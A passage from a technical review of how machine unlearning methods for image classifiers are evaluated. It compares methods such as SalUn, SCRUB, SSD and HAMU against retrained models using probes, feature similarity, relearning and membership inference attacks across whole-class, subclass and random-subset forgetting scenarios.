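After TREW, the truck detector accepted 83.63% of automobiles. Across all ten classes, the attack averaged 95.82%, almost the same as the 95.27% for retrained models, and retained accuracy averaged 94.28%, compared with 94.83% for retrained models. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, automobiles merged with trucks, as they do in a retrained network.

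These results are less impressive than they look, because TREW trains the network on almost exactly the quantity that the attack measures. U-LiRA, the stronger per-example attack, gives a more independent check. It distinguished TREW's networks from retrained ones 71.12% of the time, where 50% would be ideal. The figure was 71.91% for SCRUB and 72.57% for fine-tuning, so TREW's large lead almost disappeared. TREW still did much better than SalUn, whose figure was 97.50%. Each result comes from only three unlearned and three retrained networks, so small differences are weak evidence.

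### Do ordinary methods change more than the output layer?

Nobody would use BiasShift to honour a deletion request, so it matters more whether ordinary methods work in a similar way. Gao and colleagues ran seven methods twice, once on the whole network and once on the output layer alone. When the task was to forget one CIFAR-10 class, SalUn had zero forget accuracy in both versions, with retained accuracy of 93.19% for the whole network and 93.38% for the output layer alone. SCRUB also reached zero both times, and its retained accuracy was higher with only the output layer changed (93.12% against 91.37%). Fine-tuning the whole network left forget accuracy at 47.67%, while fine-tuning only the output layer brought it to zero.

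Changing only the output layer was enough to pass the whole-class test in most cases, but it did not always help. When SCRUB removed one CIFAR-100 class, forget accuracy was 5% if it changed only the output layer, compared with 0.2% if it changed the whole network.

Gao and colleagues used a linear probe to test what the full versions do to the earlier layers, which these experiments do not show. They froze the unlearned network's features, trained a new output layer on labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one, and measured its accuracy on test images. The probe recognised 92.57% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 92.49% after training on random labels, compared with 94.02% for the original model. During random-label unlearning, forget accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

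The geometry of a well-trained network helps to explain this. The features of each class's images cluster around a mean $\mu_k$, and the output weights $w_k$ point in the same direction, which gives those images a high score. Gao and colleagues analysed an idealised network in which every image's features equal its class mean, the means are evenly spread and unlearning does not move them. They proved that the best output layer for a gradient-ascent method then has

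$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

for the forgotten class. Its weights now point directly away from the cluster, so its images get a negative score for their own class. The cluster itself is still there for a probe to find.

### A retrained model can also recognise a class it never saw

A serious objection to this evidence is that a linear probe trains on labelled images of the forgotten class, so it may be learning the class afresh. A network that has learned to recognise trucks and ships may have features that also help detect automobiles. If so, a successful probe shows only that the network has useful features, which a network that never trained on automobiles would also have.

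Gao and colleagues also tested retrained models, and their results make the objection hard to dismiss. The table shows the probe's test accuracy on the removed classes.

| Dataset | Classes removed | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | SalUn (%) | SCRUB (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 of 10 | 94.02 | 77.35 | 92.57 | 74.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.00 | 67.33 | 89.63 | 78.23 |
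| CIFAR-100 | 1 of 100 | 75.00 | 85.20 | 77.80 | 72.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 75.90 | 60.94 | 72.66 | 66.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 of 200 | 60.80 | 46.40 | 55.60 | 56.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 66.08 | 30.36 | 56.52 | 56.90 |

SCRUB's 74.79% in the first row does not show that the class survived, because it is slightly below the probe's score in the retrained column, where the network never saw the class. With one CIFAR-100 class removed, the retrained model scores even higher than the original, so a high score there does not show what an unlearning method left behind.

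The objection does not explain SalUn's result on CIFAR-10, where the probe scored 15 points higher than on the retrained model. It is also weaker when more classes are removed. With 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes removed, the probe scores almost 36 points lower on the retrained model than on the original, because the retrained model has fewer related classes from which to learn the relevant features. SalUn and SCRUB both score 26 points above the retrained model. A probe score higher than the retrained model's is therefore good evidence of incomplete unlearning, and the gap is easier to detect when several classes are removed.

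Gao and colleagues want the probe's accuracy to go even lower than the retrained model's. They modified several methods by fixing each class's output weights at the mean of its features, so that a method can't succeed by turning the weights away. The results varied widely. With UNSIR, which first damages the network's ability to recognise the class and then repairs the rest, the probe's accuracy fell to 31.16%. With random labels, the network itself still classified 80.70% of the forgotten class correctly, so it had hardly forgotten anything. An owner who wants a class to be difficult to relearn might prefer the UNSIR result, but by the standard of retraining it is a form of over-forgetting.

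### Comparing features with those of a retrained model

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* compares two networks' features directly, without training a probe, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similar the features of every pair of images are within each network, then compares the two networks' patterns of similarity. Identical patterns score 100. The experiments removed 100 random ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50, a deeper version of ResNet-18, and compared features on images from three other datasets.

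On Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, the original model already scored 89.8 for similarity to the retrained one. Seven of the nine unlearning methods lowered that score, and only two raised it. Pseudo-labelling, which gives each forget-set image the label of the most likely remaining class, scored 91.6. DUCK, which moves each image's features towards the centre of the nearest wrong class, scored 90.7. These two were also the only methods to beat the original model on the other two datasets. Yet both had a forget accuracy of about 1%, which by that measure is nearly complete unlearning.

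A large change in the features is not a good sign in itself, because it can come from damage to the whole model. SalUn scored only 9.7 against the retrained model, but its retained accuracy had fallen to 19.7%.

The paper also found that all nine unlearned networks had features closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the unlearned networks start from the original weights, while the retrained model starts from new random ones and would differ anyway. The retrained model scores 100 because it is compared with itself, so it is unclear how high a second retrained model would score. The do-nothing baseline is a safer comparison, and by that standard the best methods made little progress.

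### Forgetting classes similar to a later task

The baseline is high partly because the removed classes are chosen at random. Removing 100 random classes from ImageNet probably leaves classes closely related to most of them among the other 900, and a network can learn much the same features from those. The original and retrained models then resemble each other, so a method that leaves the features unchanged looks good.

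*Are We Truly Forgetting?* therefore also removes ImageNet classes that resemble those in another dataset on which someone might later use the network's features. The procedure averages the features of each class in both datasets, compares the averages by cosine similarity, and removes the most similar ImageNet classes. For Office-Home, which has 65 classes, the forget set contains the closest ImageNet matches to those classes and the 35 next most similar ImageNet classes.

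This made the original and retrained models less alike than removing random classes did, and the difference grew as the forget set expanded from 100 to 300 classes. Pseudo-labelling and DUCK continued to score well on accuracy, but their feature scores fell as more classes were removed, because their features had not changed enough to match those of a retrained network. Contrastive unlearning, which pushes the features of forget-set images away from those of retained images, also had lower feature scores when the removed classes resembled the later task, although its accuracy scores stayed reasonably good.

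The choice of classes can therefore determine whether a test detects surviving features. But the test then depends on the later task, and a network may have many uses, so a method that passes for household objects might fail for birds.

### Relearning a class without any pictures of it

The linear probe and the CKA comparison both need real images. *Source-Free Class Relearning* tests whether someone with only the unlearned network and the name of the forgotten class can bring the class back. The attack generates random lists of features and passes them through the output layer. On CIFAR-10, it collects 500,000 lists for each remaining class. It keeps the 500 that the network assigns to that class most confidently, labeled as that class, and the 500 least confident, labeled as the forgotten class. It then trains only the output layer on these examples.

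The uncertain lists lie near the borders between classes, where some unlearning methods leave the forgotten images. After unlearning with Bad Teacher, for instance, the networks assigned forgotten images to other classes with 26% average confidence, compared with 96% for correctly labelled images of the remaining classes. If the forgotten images still form a tight cluster near those borders, the retrained output layer can capture the whole cluster.

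On CIFAR-10, the attack raised average accuracy on the forgotten class from 0% to 95.19% after DELETE, a recent teacher-student method, and from 8.41% to 80.92% after SalUn. The attack also produced 32.72% accuracy on retrained models, which had never seen the class, so results need to be compared with this control here too. After SCRUB, the attack produced 33.18% accuracy, almost the same as the control.

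Removing the forgotten class's row from the output layer does not prevent the attack. In a test on one class, the researchers replaced the missing row with random numbers, and accuracy after DELETE still reached 95.10%.

The attack can also lower accuracy on the remaining classes, so the paper combines both effects in a relearning score. Let $R_f$ be the gain in forget accuracy as a fraction, and $R_r$ be one minus any loss in retained accuracy. The score is

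$$RS = \frac{2R_r R_f}{R_r + R_f}$$

The excess is this score minus the retrained model's score for the same class. The headline figures are the largest excess among the classes tested, which can exaggerate a method's weakness. For SCRUB on CIFAR-10, the maximum is 0.12, but the average over the ten classes is about 0.01. For DELETE, the average is about 0.48, so it fails on more than a few classes.

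The results also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy after relearning was 46.70% for the retrained control models, 35.70% for SalUn and 75.00% for SCRUB. SalUn had done much worse than the control on CIFAR-10 but did better here, while SCRUB went from matching the control to doing much worse.

A failed attack does not prove the class is gone. When DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes together, the attack using invented examples recovered nothing. But an attack using five real images of each forgotten class raised accuracy to 39.00%, compared with 8.20% on a retrained model.

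The following table shows the CIFAR-10 results for removing one class. Each column comes from a different paper with its own networks and settings, so only comparisons with the retrained model in the same column are meaningful.

| Model | Automobiles accepted by the truck detector (%), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues | Linear probe on the forgotten class (%), Gao and colleagues | Forget accuracy after relearning (%), *Source-Free Class Relearning* |
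| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 90.10 | 77.35 | 32.72 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.65 | 89.71 | 31.98 |
| Random labels | 35.18 | 92.49 | 71.57 |
| SalUn | 6.51 | 92.57 | 80.92 |
| SCRUB | 9.74 | 74.79 | 33.18 |

SalUn and random labels miss the target on all three tests. Fine-tuning does well on two, and its high probe result comes from a run that had not finished forgetting, since forget accuracy was still 47.67%. SCRUB's features are about as useful for recognising the forgotten class as a retrained model's, but its wrong answers are completely different. A whole-class test therefore needs to check both features and wrong answers, because a method can match the retrained model on one but not the other.

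## Forgetting part of one class

In partial-class forgetting, the forget set contains some of the images with a particular label, and the rest stay in the retained set. If 100 cat photographs are deleted, for example, a network retrained without them can still learn to recognize cats from the remaining cat photographs. An unlearned network therefore usually should not have zero accuracy on the forget set.

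When only part of a class is forgotten, the forget set can be either a subclass or a random sample of the class. A random sample, such as 1,000 of the 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10, resembles the images that remain. A subclass is a group of related images that shares its label with other groups. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) gives the example of sharks within "fish". Researchers usually test subclasses on CIFAR-20, the version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels. One of those labels covers rockets, tanks, tractors, streetcars and lawnmowers. Removing every rocket leaves plenty of images with that label, but none showing that it applies to rockets.

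If $s(x)$ is the finer category of an image, which the network does not see in training, the forget set for subclass $s_f$ is

$$D_f = \{(x, y) \in D : s(x) = s_f\}$$

A random share ignores $s$ and takes images from the whole class.

### A random share of a class

A network retrained without 1,000 randomly chosen airplanes should classify them about as accurately as it classifies test airplanes, because it was trained on neither. The results of Li and colleagues fit this. Their retrained model classified 93.40% of the deleted airplanes correctly, and its test accuracy on all ten classes was 93.03%. The original model classified all 1,000 correctly, so an unlearning method that changed nothing would be 6.6 percentage points away from the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set, compared with 100 when the forget set is the whole class.

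In *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with smaller deletion requests. They deleted 100 random images from each CIFAR-10 class in turn. The retrained ResNet-18 networks classified 86.9% of the deleted images correctly on average, with a test accuracy of 85.31%. They also deleted 50 photographs of one celebrity at a time from a face recogniser, and the retrained network still recognised between 81% and 98% of the deleted photographs, depending on the celebrity. This is correct unlearning, although it may disappoint someone who hoped the network would stop recognising them.

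A tester can thus estimate the target for a random share from test images of the same class, without retraining. It is harder to know which of the deleted images a retrained network would get wrong. Niu and colleagues try to predict this with a "twin" problem. They fine-tune the original model on extra images, which makes the original model, which never trained on those images, the correct result of unlearning them. Its right and wrong answers on the extra images then serve as examples for a small classifier, which learns to predict the answers from three clues:

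- how close an image is to similar retained images
- how easily a small change to the image alters the network's answer
- how high the loss on the image is after a fresh network has trained for only one or two passes

The method then raises the loss only on deleted images that the classifier predicts a retrained network would get wrong. On CIFAR-10, this left an average gap of 4.2 points in forget accuracy, compared with 8.0 for Bad Teacher and 13.1 for fine-tuning. However, the method also lowers the loss on the other deleted images, which means training further on images it is supposed to forget. That helps match the retrained model's accuracy but could make those images easier to detect with a membership inference attack.

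### When a method forgets the whole class

The most damaging failure in this scenario is overreach, where a method forgets a whole class instead of only the requested images. This is clearest when MUBox's results for forgetting part of a class are compared with its results for forgetting all of it. The table shows both for SSD, which shrinks weights, and for two boundary methods, which move forget-set images into other classes.

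| Model | Forget accuracy, 5,000 airplanes removed (%) | Forget accuracy, 1,000 airplanes removed (%) | Retained accuracy, 1,000 removed (%) | Test accuracy, 1,000 removed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.24 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 93.40 | 100.00 | 93.03 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.33 | 82.37 |
| Boundary-S | 21.76 | 22.50 | 91.53 | 82.82 |
| Boundary-E | 23.68 | 22.60 | 91.49 | 82.69 |

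The retrained model's forget accuracy is 0% when all the airplanes are removed from the training set and 93.40% when 4,000 of them stay. Each of the three unlearning methods has almost the same forget accuracy in both cases. When 4,000 airplanes stay, SSD is therefore 93.40 points below the retrained model, and the boundary methods are about 71 points below it.

The retained accuracy suggests that SSD also stopped recognizing the other airplanes. The retained set has 49,000 images, 4,000 of them airplanes. A network that got every airplane wrong and everything else right would score 91.84%, and SSD scored 91.33%. All three methods also lost more than 1,000 correct answers on the test set, which contains only 1,000 airplanes, so they must have become less accurate on other classes. Their test accuracy is lower than the 84.15% of a model retrained without any airplanes.

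SSD's selection rule helps to explain the result. For each weight $\theta_i$, it calculates an importance $I_i$, the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight. It does this once for the forget set and once for the full training set. If

$$I_i(D_f) > \alpha\, I_i(D)$$

then it multiplies the weight by $\lambda I_i(D)/I_i(D_f)$, or by 1 if that is smaller. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are settings. Suppose that a weight matters only for airplanes, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. Its importance averaged over the airplanes is then ten times its importance averaged over the whole training set. A random fifth of the airplanes has nearly the same average as all of them, so the ratio is again about ten, and SSD shrinks the weight by about the same amount. Nothing in the rule protects the 4,000 airplanes that should stay.

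MUBox used each method's original settings, which may also have contributed. *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) found that SSD could remove rockets from CIFAR-100, where they are a whole class, with $\alpha$ from about 10 to 80. Removing the same pictures from CIFAR-20, where they are a subclass, worked only with $\alpha$ from about 5 to 25. A setting chosen for one scenario may therefore fail in another. A method that works only within a narrow range of settings is risky in practice, because the person handling a deletion request has no retrained model to compare with.

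Some common measures give better scores to methods that forget too much. Li and colleagues expect effective unlearning to increase the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack labels as unseen. Under the attack based on confidence, this share was 100% for SSD and 13.70% for the retrained model. They describe SSD's scores as consistently high across all five attacks, while noting its loss of accuracy. Measured by the gap to retraining, however, SSD's 100% is a failure. Two of the five attacks are also useless here, because they labelled all the deleted airplanes as unseen even when applied to the original model.

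A method can also have a forget accuracy of zero without damaging the class. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a network on the full training set, with random labels for the 100 deleted images and correct labels for everything else. It classified none of the 100 correctly, but its test accuracy was 85.43%, slightly above the retrained model's. The other 4,900 images of the class kept their correct labels, which is probably why the network learned wrong labels for the 100 images without changing how it classified the rest of the class. It can still recognize new images of the class, but this is over-forgetting, and it makes the deleted images conspicuous.

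Forget accuracy alone cannot show whether a method has forgotten more of the class than it was asked to. A test also needs the accuracy on other images of the same class, which falls only if the method has gone too far. Many methods in MUBox fail in the opposite way and leave forget accuracy at 100%, as if they had done nothing.

### Hidden subclasses

For a subclass, the right forget accuracy depends on how much the deleted images resemble the remaining images with the same label. Foster et al. took the subclass test from earlier work by Golatkar et al. and Chundawat et al., and used rockets and the sea as the subclasses. Schoepf et al. added three others. The table gives forget accuracy for a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT).

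| Subclass removed | Others with the same label | ResNet-18, original (%) | ResNet-18, retrained (%) | ViT, original (%) | ViT, retrained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | Apples, oranges, pears, sweet peppers | 72.22 | 10.48 | 97.05 | 26.57 |
| Rockets | Lawnmowers, streetcars, tanks, tractors | 79.34 | 10.74 | 94.53 | 22.26 |
| Lamps | Clocks, keyboards, telephones, televisions | 72.66 | 22.95 | 89.58 | 34.55 |
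| Babies | Boys, girls, men, women | 86.98 | 80.03 | 96.44 | 93.23 |
| Sea | Clouds, forests, mountains, plains | 96.27 | 91.47 | 99.22 | 95.12 |

A network that has learned to recognise boys and girls as people will also recognise most babies as people, but training on tractors does little to help it classify rockets. Removing rockets is therefore much like removing a whole class, and the do-nothing gap for the vision transformer is 72 points. Removing the sea is much like removing a random share of a class, and the gap is only 4 points.

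A method's results on one subclass can therefore be misleading. UNSIR left the vision transformer with a forget accuracy of 94.25% on the sea, close to the 95.12% of a model retrained without the sea. On rockets, it left an accuracy of 74.93%, which is 53 points higher than the retrained model's. UNSIR probably came close to the retrained model on the sea only because it changed little. Amnesiac unlearning, which assigns random labels, reduced accuracy on the sea too far, to 21.42%.

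The correct result of a membership inference attack also depends on which images are forgotten. Foster and colleagues' attack labelled 52% of the sea pictures as training images on a ResNet-18 retrained without them. For rockets, the figure was 4%. After Bad Teacher it was zero for both, which is far from the correct result for the sea, even though it looks ideal.

Averaging across subclasses can hide these differences. *NOVO* (Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) reports an average forget accuracy of 54.3% over the five subclasses for retrained vision transformers. None of the five is close to that figure, since two are above 90% and three are below 35%. Roy and colleagues also treat a lower forget accuracy as better, so they rank their own method, at 14.4%, ahead of SSD, at 43.5%, even though SSD is much closer to the retrained average. They correctly explain that similar subclasses keep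 the accuracy above zero, but they treat this as a limit on forgetting rather than as the right result.

### Damage to the rest of the label

Unlearning that goes too far on a subclass harms its siblings, the other subclasses with the same label. Schoepf and colleagues' adaptive version of SSD, which sets $\alpha$ automatically, is a likely example. When it removed babies from the ResNet-18, it reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero, although the retrained model scored 80.03%. Retained accuracy fell from 82.45% to 78.84%, or 3.6 points. Boys, girls, men and women make up about 4% of the retained set, and the original network classified roughly nine in ten of them correctly. Misclassifying all of them would lower retained accuracy by about 3.7 points, so the method may have removed almost the entire "people" label.

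A fall of less than four points is easy to overlook, and measuring accuracy on the siblings separately is the best way to catch the problem. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (Chakrabarti and Baranwal, 2026) did this for CIFAR-100 subclasses on a ResNet-18 trained with the 20 broad labels. The original network's average accuracy was 82.83% on the forget set, on the siblings and on the retained classes as a whole.

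| Method | Forgotten subclass (%) | Siblings (%) | All retained subclasses (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 82.83 | 82.83 | 82.83 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, descent on the retained set | 25.76 | 78.61 | 81.24 |
| Bad Teacher | 27.39 | 77.41 | 78.01 |
| DELETE | 18.41 | 40.57 | 77.69 |
| Boundary unlearning | 9.85 | 26.61 | 60.69 |

Bad Teacher and DELETE have almost the same accuracy across all retained subclasses, but DELETE loses half its accuracy on the siblings of the forgotten subclass. Only four of the 99 retained subclasses are siblings, so even a large drop on them has little effect on overall accuracy. Boundary unlearning does even worse and also loses accuracy on unrelated labels.

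The comparison has no retrained model, so it can't show whether a forget accuracy of 25% is too high or too low. This matters less for the siblings because they remain in the training data, and a good method should leave their accuracy almost unchanged. The averages hide large differences between subclasses, with a standard deviation of about 22 points for the siblings after boundary unlearning.

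Chakrabarti and Baranwal's own method, ERASE, doesn't change the network's weights, so they still contain everything the network learned from the deleted images. When the network predicts the broad label that includes the forgotten subclass, ERASE adds a fixed pattern to the image, scaled to the image's brightness, and runs the network again. The pattern combines a direction that raises the loss on the forgotten subclass with one that lowers it on the sibling subclasses. Accuracy on the siblings was 76.01%.

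### Why removing an output cannot work

Disabling the output for a class is enough to pass many whole-class tests. This cannot work when the forget set is only part of a class, because the images to be retained share the same output. For example, lowering the "vehicles" score until the network stops classifying rockets as vehicles will also make it misclassify many tractors and tanks, and removing the output will make it misclassify all of them.

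Roy and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-20 by discarding the output weights for the labels that contained their forgotten subclasses. Accuracy on the retained data was 76.7%, compared with 96.7% for their own method. They do not say how many outputs they discarded at once, but the drop suggests it was all five. Those five labels contain 20 of the 95 retained subclasses, and misclassifying all 20 would reduce an accuracy of 96.7% to about 76.3%.

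Partial-class tests are a useful check on methods that do well at forgetting whole classes, because a method that succeeds only by suppressing the class's output will fail them whatever its settings.

### From a whole class to a random subset

The mixing experiment in *How Hard Can It Be?* varies how a class is split between the forget set and the retained set. It starts with all 5,000 images of the class in the forget set and replaces a fraction $\rho$ of them, called the mixing ratio, with random images, a few of which come from the same class. At $\rho = 0.5$, about 2,600 images of the class are in the forget set and 2,400 are in the retained set. At $\rho = 1$, the forget set is a random subset of the training data, and about 4,500 images of the class remain in the retained set.

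Turning the dial changes how the two goals of unlearning interact. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retained set, which point in the direction that raises each loss fastest. A small training step on the retained set, at learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the forget set by approximately

$$\Delta L_f \approx -\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$$

If the forget-set gradient $g_f$ and the retained-set gradient $g_r$ point in similar directions, training on the retained set also lowers the loss on the forget set, which is the opposite of forgetting. The paper measures hardness by their dot product, $\kappa = g_f \cdot g_r$. In tests on a ResNet-20, a small network, the correlation between $\kappa$ and the mixing ratio was about 0.99.

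The paper's method, HAMU, looks for a change in the weights, $\Delta w$, that satisfies

$$\min_{\Delta w}\; g_r \cdot \Delta w \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot \Delta w \ge Q, \quad \lVert \Delta w \rVert \le R$$

Each step must raise the forget-set loss by at least $Q$, do as little harm as possible to the retained set, and be no longer than $R$. If both gradients have length 1 and $Q$ is half of $R$, which corresponds to the paper's default settings, the result depends only on the angle between the gradients. When they are at least 120 degrees apart, ordinary training on the retained set causes enough forgetting. When they are less than 30 degrees apart, no permitted step can forget enough without raising the retained-set loss. Between those angles, a step can forget enough without raising the retained-set loss, but it lowers that loss less than ordinary training would.

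The experiments measured how much each method raised the loss on the forget set and lowered it on the retained set. At $\rho = 0$, HAMU did both, and so did a simpler method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retained set. As $\rho$ rose, the achievable gains in forgetting and usefulness shrank for all the methods.

At $\rho = 0.75$, gradient ascent raised the loss on both the forget set and the retained set, so it forgot but also damaged the network. Fine-tuning and SCRUB lowered the loss on both, so the network became better at classifying the images it was supposed to forget. Only HAMU still improved noticeably on one goal without getting worse on the other. At $\rho = 1$, the version of HAMU that guarantees forgetting hurt performance on the retained set, and a second version that protects the retained set failed to forget.

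These results are good evidence that the two goals conflict more when the forget set and the retained set share a class. They are weaker evidence about how close each method came to correct unlearning, because the experiment compares losses before and after unlearning but doesn't compare them with a retrained model's losses. The correct amount of forgetting also shrinks as $\rho$ approaches 1, because a retrained network classifies more of the deleted images correctly. A small rise in loss at $\rho = 1$ may therefore be close to correct, and a large one would be over-forgetting.

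## Forgetting a random subset of all classes

In random-subset forgetting, the forget set is $m$ images drawn uniformly at random from the whole training set, regardless of label, so every class loses roughly the same share of its images. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so they could expect to remove about 100 images from each class, give or take ten, and retain about 4,900. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Challenging Forgets* that evaluations of unlearning in image classifiers rely heavily on this scenario.

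### Why a retrained model treats the forget set as test data

The retrained model has not trained on either the forget set or the test set, so the forget set is in effect a second test set, as it is when forgetting a random share of one class. If the training and test images come from the same source, the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set should on average equal its test accuracy.

In any single run the two will differ a little. If the model classifies a share $p$ of new images correctly, its accuracy on $m$ randomly drawn images has a standard error of

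$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For 1,000 images and an accuracy of 90%, this is about 0.9 percentage points.

Fan and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after removing random sets of four sizes, with ten trials for each size. The table compares the spread they found between trials with the spread the formula predicts.

| Share removed | Retrained model, forget accuracy (%) | Retrained model, test accuracy (%) | Standard deviation of forget accuracy, observed (points) | Standard deviation, predicted (points) |
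| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 94.15 | 93.17 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| 5% | 94.08 | 94.51 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 94.72 | 94.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 94.24 | 94.04 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The two accuracies are always within a percentage point of each other. The observed spread is also close to the predicted spread, except in the first row, and ten trials give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. So most of the variation in a retrained model's forget accuracy seems to be sampling error.

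MUBox fits the theory less well. Its retrained model classified 90.10% of the forget set and 92.93% of the test set correctly, a difference of about three standard errors. The cause could be an unusually difficult draw or some difference in how the benchmark processed the two sets of images, and a single run isn't enough to tell which. The discrepancy has little effect on the gap between the unlearned and retrained models, because both classify the same 1,000 images and a difficult draw lowers the accuracy of both. It matters more when a tester skips retraining and uses test accuracy as the target.

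### How much there is to unlearn

The original model's forget accuracy is simply its accuracy on training images. The retrained model's is close to its accuracy on new images. For a random forget set, therefore,

$$\text{do-nothing gap} \approx \text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}$$

This difference is called the generalisation gap, and it depends much more on the dataset and the network than on which images are drawn. In MUBox, the original model classifies all 1,000 images correctly, so the do-nothing gap is 9.9 points. Cadet and colleagues removed a random 10% of the training images from CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18 is much less accurate on new images. The original model had a forget accuracy of 98% and the retrained model 55%, so the do-nothing gap was 43 points.

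On CIFAR-10, the small gap makes it hard to tell a good method from one that does nothing. Six of the methods in MUBox, including SCRUB, ℓ1-sparsity and both boundary methods, left forget accuracy at exactly 100%. Their test accuracy was within a percentage point of the original model's, so they would rate highly if judged on that alone.

The next table shows some of the benchmark's results. PGU restricts the direction of each update to protect what the network learned from the retained images. MSG, which came second in the NeurIPS competition, resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then trains on the retained set. The last column gives the share of the forget set that an attack classifies as unseen, based on the network's confidence.

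| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Forget minus test (points) | Labelled unseen (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.24 | +6.76 | 0.40 |
| Retrained | 90.10 | 100.00 | 92.93 | −2.83 | 19.00 |
| SCRUB | 100.00 | 100.00 | 93.26 | +6.74 | 0.50 |
| Bad Teacher | 98.70 | 100.00 | 92.42 | +6.28 | 11.20 |
| SalUn | 98.60 | 100.00 | 92.64 | +5.96 | 15.00 |
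| PGU | 94.70 | 100.00 | 92.81 | +1.89 | 6.00 |
| MSG | 87.90 | 88.00 | 84.20 | +3.70 | 13.90 |
| SSD | 52.00 | 52.72 | 50.14 | +1.86 | 44.90 |

MSG has the smallest gap in forget accuracy of any method in the table, at 2.2 points below the retrained model. But the network has become less accurate on both the forget set and the images it was supposed to keep. Its retained accuracy is 88.00%, almost the same as its forget accuracy.

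Subtracting test accuracy from forget accuracy helps to distinguish forgetting from general damage, because damage lowers both figures while forgetting lowers only forget accuracy. By this measure, MSG closes about a third of the gap between the original and retrained models, and PGU closes about half. The measure is not useful for a network as badly damaged as SSD's, which misclassifies about half of all images.

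Fine-tuning has the same weakness in the experiments by Fan and colleagues. When they used it to remove a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned networks averaged 94.92% accuracy on the forget set, only 0.2 points from the retrained model's 94.72%. But their test accuracy was 91.02%, compared with 94.38% for the retrained model. They were still almost four points more accurate on the images they should have forgotten than on new ones.

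The differences between methods are much clearer on CIFAR-100. After Cadet and colleagues tuned each method's settings, fine-tuning lowered forget accuracy from 98% to 55%, the same as the retrained model's, with a test accuracy of 54%. Fine-tuning only the last layers left forget accuracy at 83%. Gradient ascent lowered forget accuracy to 33%, but it also lowered retained accuracy to 34%.

### Simple attacks mistake easy images for training images

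Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, argue that accuracy on the forget set does not necessarily measure forgetting, because a network classifies some easy images correctly whether or not it trained on them. They instead consider unlearning successful if an attacker cannot tell the forget set from the test set. This criterion suits random forget sets particularly well because a model retrained without the forget set treats both sets alike. The attack should therefore be 50% accurate, which the tester knows without retraining a model. The criterion would be wrong for forgetting a whole class, because a retrained model misclassifies every image in that class.

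Di and colleagues also use the criterion as a training goal. Their method minimises

$$L(D_r; \theta) + \alpha\, M(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the retained set, $M$ is the success of an attacker who has adapted to the current weights $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A network trained like this should do well against the attack it trained against, so a tester needs to use a different one.

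Simple attacks can also give contradictory results. MUBox uses five, but one of them, based on whether the network's answer is correct, adds little because its score is usually 100 minus forget accuracy. Among the other four, the share of forget-set images labelled as unseen was four points lower for SalUn than for the retrained model under the confidence attack, and 19 points lower under an attack that uses all the output probabilities. By these two measures, SalUn forgot too little. But the share was nine points higher under an attack based on modified entropy, which combines the network's uncertainty with its confidence in the correct label, so by that measure SalUn forgot too much.

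Cadet and colleagues found a deeper problem when they retrained ten networks on CIFAR-100, leaving out the same forget set each time. They used a simple attack to guess whether each image came from the forget set or the test set. The attack was right about half the time overall, as it should be, but it identified 10% of the forget set correctly on all ten networks. If each guess were an independent coin toss, this would happen to about 0.1% of the images.

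None of these networks had trained on the images, so the attack can't have detected any trace of them. It probably labelled certain images as forget-set images every time because their loss is always low. An attack that uses the same rule for all images cannot distinguish images the network trained on from images that are easy to classify.

### How U-LiRA judges each image separately

U-LiRA, the per-example attack, avoids the problem by comparing the network under attack with two groups of other networks, called shadow models. One group was trained on the particular image and then unlearned it, and the other was never trained on it.

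For each network, the attack takes the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct label and converts it to

$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. It fits a normal distribution to each group's values, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$ for the unlearned group and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ for the group that never saw the image. If the network under attack has the value $o$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the image is

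$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + \mathcal{N}(o;\, \mu_r, \sigma_r^2)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of the normal curve at $o$.

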